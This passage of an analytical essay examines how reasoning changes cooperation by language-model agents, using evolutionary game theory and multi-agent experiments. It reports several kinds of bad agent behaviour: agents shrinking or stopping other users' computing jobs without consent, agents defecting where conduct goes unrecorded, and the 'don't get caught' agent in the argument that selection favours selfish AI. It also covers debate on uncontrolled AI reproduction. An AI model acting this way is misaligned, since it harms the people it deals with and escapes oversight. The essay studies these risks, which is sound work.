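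For a strong test, researchers could take one model, force an immediate answer in some trials and allow several lengths of reasoning in others, and use many paraphrases with shuffled labels. They could state clearly whether each game is one-shot or repeated, and include a harmony game to detect confusion. If the model fit the social heuristics hypothesis, reasoning would reduce cooperation only in the one-shot game. If cooperation fell in all three games, the model would more likely be confused or following a rule that players should defect. Replacing the reasoning with an unrelated passage of the same length would help show whether the effect comes from the arguments or just from writing text before answering.

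### Why similar behaviour need not have a similar cause

Li and Shirado compare their models to people who give spontaneously and become greedy when they calculate. But the evidence that people behave this way has weakened. Recent meta-analyses that count all participants estimate that promoting intuition increases cooperation by about 1 to 3 percentage points on average, whereas o1 cooperated 76 points less than GPT-4o, so the models fit the pattern in the 2012 paper's title more closely than people do.

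The proposed causes differ as well. The social heuristics hypothesis attributes people's habit of cooperating to its benefits in daily life, but GPT-4o has no history of benefiting from colleagues and neighbours. Li and Shirado suggest that its generosity comes from training in which human feedback favoured helpful answers. A model could learn to give cooperative answers because evaluators like them, even if cooperation had never benefited any player.

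Their explanation for the second half of the pattern is more speculative. They trace reasoning techniques partly to programs that learned to beat poker players, and suggest that reasoning models may have inherited a tendency to treat other players as opponents. This would explain defection in a prisoner's dilemma, but a general tendency is hard to reconcile with newer models' high cooperation towards generous partners. A simpler possibility is that developers train reasoning models heavily on problems with one correct answer, and the standard correct answer to a one-shot dilemma is to defect.

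A shared cause should also produce similar behaviour in related tasks. People seem to become less honest when they deliberate, but the models that Yuan and colleagues tested became more honest. And if reasoning exposed the self-interest beneath a cooperative habit, it should have had a similar effect in Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash, because they were about equally cooperative before they reasoned. Instead, cooperation in the public goods game fell by 6 points in one and 98 in the other.

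## What the evolutionary model implies for AI agents

Bear and Rand built their model to explain human behaviour, but it applies to any agents that meet in pairs, give something up to think, and become more common when they earn more. AI agents that book, buy and negotiate for people may come to meet these conditions, and many will be able to think over a small decision while giving up less than a busy person would. The formulas used here are published results about the model, but applying them to AI agents is an inference. The payoffs are calculated from the formulas.

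### When deliberation gets cheaper

A dual-process cooperator deliberates to learn which game it is in whenever doing so lowers its payoff by no more than T = c(1 − p). This threshold does not depend on d, the most that deliberating can lower the payoff. When thinking becomes easier and d falls, the threshold stays the same but the agent deliberates more often. It deliberates in a fraction c(1 − p)/d of its interactions, and in all of them once d has fallen to c(1 − p).

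The table shows a population of dual-process cooperators with b = 4, c = 1 and p = 0.5.

| Highest cost of deliberating (d) | Meetings in which an agent deliberates | One-shot games in which it cooperates | Average spent on deliberation | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25% | 75% | 0.063 | 2.563 |
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 0.125 | 2.125 |
| 0.5 | 100% | 0% | 0.25 | 1.25 |
| 0.25 | 100% | 0% | 0.125 | 1.375 |
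| Near 0 | 100% | 0% | Near 0 | 1.5 |

If nobody deliberated, everyone would earn 3. Agents cooperate in every reciprocal game at all five values of d, so strategic cooperation survives and only pure cooperation disappears. As d falls from 2 to 0.5, the total payoff that agents give up to think quadruples, and they use that thinking to withhold gifts worth four times as much to the recipient as to the giver. Below 0.5, no one-shot cooperation remains, so payoffs recover as thinking uses up less of them, but only to 1.5, because half of all meetings now produce nothing.

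Each agent nevertheless gains by reducing the effort its own deliberation takes. Suppose d is 1 for everyone except one agent, whose d is close to 0. That agent detects every one-shot game, while its partners still cooperate in half of them, so it earns 2.5 instead of 2.125. If d is already 0 for everyone else, an agent with d = 1 earns 1.125 and could earn 1.5 by lowering its d to 0. Developers who compete to lower their agents' d are therefore in a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by lowering d whatever the others do, but when they all lower it, their agents earn 1.5 instead of 2.125.

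The effect is the opposite where reciprocal games are rare. At p = 0.2 and d = 1, selection favours intuitive defectors, who earn nothing. Agents that always deliberate can replace them once p(b − c) exceeds d, which here requires d below 0.6. They cooperate in the reciprocal games and defect in the rest, and at d = 0.5 they earn 0.35 on average. Easier deliberation, which destroys generosity among agents with a cooperative habit, can therefore create strategic cooperation in a population of intuitive defectors.

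All this assumes that deliberation is always right. At 90% accuracy, agents stop deliberating once p reaches 0.75, even if deliberation is free. At p = 0.8, deliberation is worthwhile only if its accuracy exceeds about 92%, and if it is free, going from 90% to perfect accuracy would lower the average payoff from 3 to 2.4. Making AI agents better at predicting whether anyone will hold them to account could therefore harm pure cooperation more than making them faster would. Bear and colleagues treat accuracy as a fixed feature of the environment and list this as a limitation.

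Thinking still costs AI agents time and money. In Li and Shirado's experiments, the reasoning model o1 took 25.89 seconds on average to respond, while GPT-4o took 1.85. The evolutionary model predicts that habitual generosity would disappear first from larger transactions, because half a minute of computing costs little compared with the value of a thousand-dollar contract but may cost too much for a favour worth a tenth of a cent. The cost of an AI agent's thinking may also be fairly predictable, since it depends largely on the length of the reasoning. Jagau and van Veelen showed that when costs cluster in this way, selection can also favour agents that defect by default and cooperate after thinking.

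### Reputation, copies and readable reasoning

Logs of agents' actions, lasting identities and public records of past conduct would raise p, because more interactions would have later consequences. With d = 1, raising p from 0.5 to 0.8 raises one-shot cooperation from 50% to 80% and the average payoff from 2.125 to 2.86. If deliberation takes almost no effort, the same change raises the payoff from 1.5 to 2.4, but one-shot cooperation stays at zero. Agents that always check would behave well where their conduct is recorded and defect wherever they found it wasn't. Log coverage therefore matters more for them than for people, who tend to keep their good habits even where nothing is recorded.

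Records are also useless if nobody acts on them. Li and Shirado let language models pay to punish a player who had failed to cooperate with someone else. GPT-4o did so in 98 of 100 trials, and the reasoning model o1 in 59. Gemini's reasoning model also punished less often than its non-reasoning counterpart (81 trials against 100), but DeepSeek's punished slightly more often (100 against 95). The evidence that reasoning agents leave enforcement to others is therefore mixed, but if they do, an environment that relies on agents to police each other could have a lower p than its designers intended.

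Many AI agents run on the same few language models, so copies will often meet. This resembles assortment, which Mosleh and Rand found to reduce deliberation. Once the level of assortment, a, exceeds c/b, agents do best by cooperating, even in games they know are one-shot and no matter how little effort deliberation takes. A developer who cared about the combined earnings of all copies would reach the same conclusion without evolution, since cooperating takes c from one copy and, with probability a, gives b to another.

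The comparison holds only if copies follow the same strategy. Two agents that share a language model may follow different strategies if they have different instructions and users, and a user who gains by exploiting other copies has a reason to change the instructions. Acting alike also doesn't always help. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) describes tasks in which agents do better by spreading out over several options. It reports that when identical agents saw the same record of an earlier success, all of them chose the same option in all 24 runs. One way to let them respond differently was to give each agent a private random number and a rule that sent agents with low numbers to the other option.

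Readable reasoning could make AI agents more like the helper in the envelope game, whom partners trust because they can see that she has not looked at what she would gain by defecting. Few people can show a stranger their train of thought, but an AI agent's operator could publish the agent's reasoning. This would help only if the published text reflected the computation that produced the choice. An agent might work out that a game is one-shot without writing it down, or do the calculation before it meets its partner and then follow a policy that looks like a habit. Trust in the envelope game can survive some concealment but few false alarms, in which a partner wrongly concludes that the helper looked. An agent that reasons at length for innocent purposes would often cause such mistakes.

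### Where the comparison fails

In Bear and Rand's model, an agent's intuition is whichever response earned the most for its ancestors or the agents it copied. A language model's first answer comes from its training instead, so it may not suit the environment where the agent works. An agent might cooperate by default in a market full of defectors, or defect by default among regular partners. The condition p > c/b therefore can't predict an AI agent's default, but it can indicate which defaults would last if selection later acted on them.

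The model also holds p and d fixed, but agents that think may change both. *Cyclical population dynamics of automatic versus controlled processing* (Rand, Tomlin and colleagues, 2017) models this kind of feedback for decisions in general. Agents that use controlled processing choose better but spend more effort, and as they spread, they change both the benefit of control and the effort it takes. The population often swings between controlled and automatic processing, because agents that use control create conditions in which automatic agents do well. AI agents might produce similar feedback. For example, if deliberation took little effort and led to widespread exploitation, people might demand records and penalties, which would raise p and make checking less worthwhile. This is speculation, but it is a reason not to read the table above as a forecast.

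A more basic difference is that Bear and Rand's agents deliberate to find out whether they would gain by defecting, while an AI agent can deliberate to find out what a written rule requires. OpenAI, for example, has trained reasoning models to recall and apply written safety policies before they answer. That training mainly covers harmful requests, not generosity to strangers, but the same method could in principle work for a rule such as "do not exploit a counterpart, even when nobody will know".

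With such a rule, making deliberation easier has the opposite effect. If every agent deliberated to apply the rule and cooperated in all its games, the average payoff with b = 4, c = 1 and p = 0.5 would approach 3, rather than 1.5, as the effort of deliberating fell to zero. But a single rule-following agent among effortless deliberators that follow their own interest would earn 1 per meeting, while they would earn 1.5 from each other, so someone would have to keep the rule in use despite the loss.

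An AI agent may also deliberate for the benefit of its user. If the user wants only the best price, Bear and Rand's model applies almost unchanged, with the user's earnings as the payoff. Delegation could then remove generosity that people now show out of habit. For example, a traveller in a hurry may leave a fair tip in a town she will never revisit, but an agent paying her bill has time to check whether she will return and could skip the tip if she won't. If she tells the agent to treat people fairly, the same ability to deliberate helps it do so.

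AI agents that serve different users can produce bad results even when none of them is calculating how to exploit the others. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared teams in which each agent served one user with a single coordinator that served everyone. It tested up to five language models in 77 scenarios, such as researchers sharing a computing budget and patients competing for appointments at a full clinic. In the computing scenarios, teams of Claude Opus 5 agents that could message each other achieved 30% of the best possible value, while the coordinator achieved 64%. Teams that could not communicate achieved 7%.

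Much of the trouble was poor coordination. As teams grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% to 10%. When personal assistants shared an order or booking, the agent that completed it had almost always been sent the relevant request, but the request was in its context only 47 to 67% of the time. But GPT and Qwen agents also stopped or shrank other users' computing jobs without consent about four to seven times per run, while Claude Opus 5 never did. Runs with this interference usually scored higher than other runs of the same scenario, so an act that wronged one user could still benefit the group.

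In the clinic, agents often offered an urgent patient a later date or a place on a waiting list instead of moving a routine appointment. Paliskara and colleagues gave them written instructions not to do this, to act on information that arrived through relatives, and to finish the booking before ending the call. With these instructions, Claude Opus 5 got the urgent patient an appointment in time and the displaced patient a new one in 95.3% of cases, up from 70.5% and above the coordinator's 84.3%. The agents were not under selection, since none reproduced or disappeared according to its success, but the result shows that what agents do when thinking takes little effort depends heavily on the procedure they have to follow.

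### The argument that selection favours selfish AI

Selection could bring AI agents closer to Bear and Rand's model, whatever their developers intended. Hendrycks (2023) argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that competition between companies and between countries will act as natural selection on AI. Agents will differ, users will copy the more successful ones, and the rest will fall out of use. Since selection tends to produce selfish behaviour, he expects the most influential agents to pursue their own interests with little regard for people.

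One of his examples closely matches the difference between a fixed rule and deliberate defection. A company might instruct its agent never to break the law, while a rival tells its agent not to get caught. The second agent may seldom break the law, but it will generally do better because it can do so whenever this is profitable and safe. In Bear and Rand's terms, it checks whether the game is one-shot. Its advantage depends on others being unable to tell the two agents apart, because customers who could might refuse to deal with it.

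Hendrycks also considers whether the mechanisms usually used to explain cooperation would protect people. He thinks reciprocity would last only as long as humans had something to offer, and that kinship would lead AIs to favour each other, since they resemble one another far more than they resemble us. He grants that reciprocity needs no explicit calculation if helping has become an intuitive habit. Bear and Rand's model suggests that such a habit would give people little protection from agents that can deliberate with little effort, because an agent that deliberated would notice when a person could no longer return its help.

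He also does not expect better reasoning to make AI agents moral. For that to happen, reason would have to be able to discover moral truths, those truths would have to be good for humans, and the agents would have to act on them. He recommends combining several imperfect safeguards, including carefully designed training objectives, internal constraints that work like a conscience, and institutions in which cooperative AIs restrain the others.

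### Experiments on selection

Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, had language-model agents play a game in which a donor gives up part of its resources and the recipient gets twice that amount. Donors saw information about the recipient's reputation, so giving could benefit them in the long run. The researchers instructed the agents to finish with as many resources as possible and told them that the best-performing half would survive. New agents received advice from the survivors and then wrote their own strategies. Over ten generations, cooperation rose among agents based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, did not rise reliably with Gemini 1.5, and fell with GPT-4o.

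The payoffs were the same for all three, so payoffs alone can't explain the difference. Bear and Rand's model partly allows for this, because it has two stable strategies when p is high enough, and the starting population can determine which one takes over. But GPT-4o was highly cooperative in Li and Shirado's single decisions, so a generous first answer does not guarantee lasting cooperation over generations. The experiment also can't separate the effect of selection from a tendency of each language model to drift in one direction when it writes new strategies.

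*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) dealt with that problem by adding a condition without selection. The experiment was not about cooperation, but it shows selection acting on how much agents think. Twenty copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6, differing only in their instructions, solved multiplication problems with five-digit numbers for 25 rounds. Each answer earned 100 units. One market fined agents 500 units for a wrong answer, and the other charged them one unit for each token (a short piece of text) they wrote. Agents that went bankrupt were replaced by new ones with altered copies of the most profitable survivors' instructions.

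| Condition | Correct answers, first to last round | Tokens per answer, first to last round |
|---|---|---|
| Fines for wrong answers | 37% to 94% | 312 to 443 |
| Charge for tokens | 37% to 10% | 309 to 160 |
| No selection | 38% to 67% | 310 to 383 |

In the market that charged for tokens, the surviving instructions told agents to be silent and show no steps. In eight of ten runs, the whole final population descended from a single founder. The agents never learned the market's rules or how well they had done, so they could not have planned any of this.

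Both results fit the logic of the deliberation threshold, by which an agent should pay for reasoning only up to the value of the mistakes it prevents. When mistakes lost the agent nothing, reasoning was not worth paying for. The market did not penalise accuracy itself, but accuracy collapsed because the language model needed written steps to get the sums right. If AI agents had to pay for their reasoning in a market for social decisions, selection might similarly leave them with whatever they do by default without reasoning. The experiment also shows how differently copies of one language model can behave when their instructions differ, which weakens the comparison between copies and assortment.

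### Replies to the selection argument

Boudry and Friederich (2025), in *The Selfish Machine*, accept that superintelligent AIs would be a grave danger if they reproduced without human supervision and competed in a truly Darwinian way. They deny that this describes AI development so far, which they compare to domestication. Human Progress' *Will Humanity Be Subjugated by Superintelligent AIs?* uses dogs to illustrate how the outcome depends on who controls reproduction. Breeders don't let a dog that attacks people have puppies, so selection has favoured gentleness towards humans.

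In *Evolvable AI*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) similarly distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which humans set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment. They think current trends may soon lead to AI that evolves. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, they point out that AI systems could pass on acquired traits and improve themselves by design, without waiting for useful mutations, and they want humans to keep complete, centralised control of AI reproduction. Boudry replies in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that in the cutting-edge methods they cite, humans still define the benchmarks and decide what gets copied. Both sides think unsupervised reproduction would be dangerous, but they disagree about how soon it could happen.

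Controlling which agents reproduce may not be enough to prevent unwanted behavior. Pilgrim and colleagues controlled every step of their experiment, but one of their markets still produced agents that were nearly always wrong, because it selected only on the number of tokens. Similarly, a company that keeps whichever agents earn the most for its customers may unintentionally select for deliberate defectors if it doesn't measure how those agents treat strangers.

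A developer, like a breeder, can keep a trait that blind selection would remove. The developer could retain agents that cooperate in one-shot games on principle and accept the loss, which is c(1 − p) per meeting when the other agents can deliberate without reducing their payoffs. Such an agent earns a third less than its rivals at p = 0.5, but only a twelfth less at p = 0.8. Records and reputations that raise p would therefore reduce the loss from keeping these agents, though agents that calculate their own payoffs would still defect in one-shot games.
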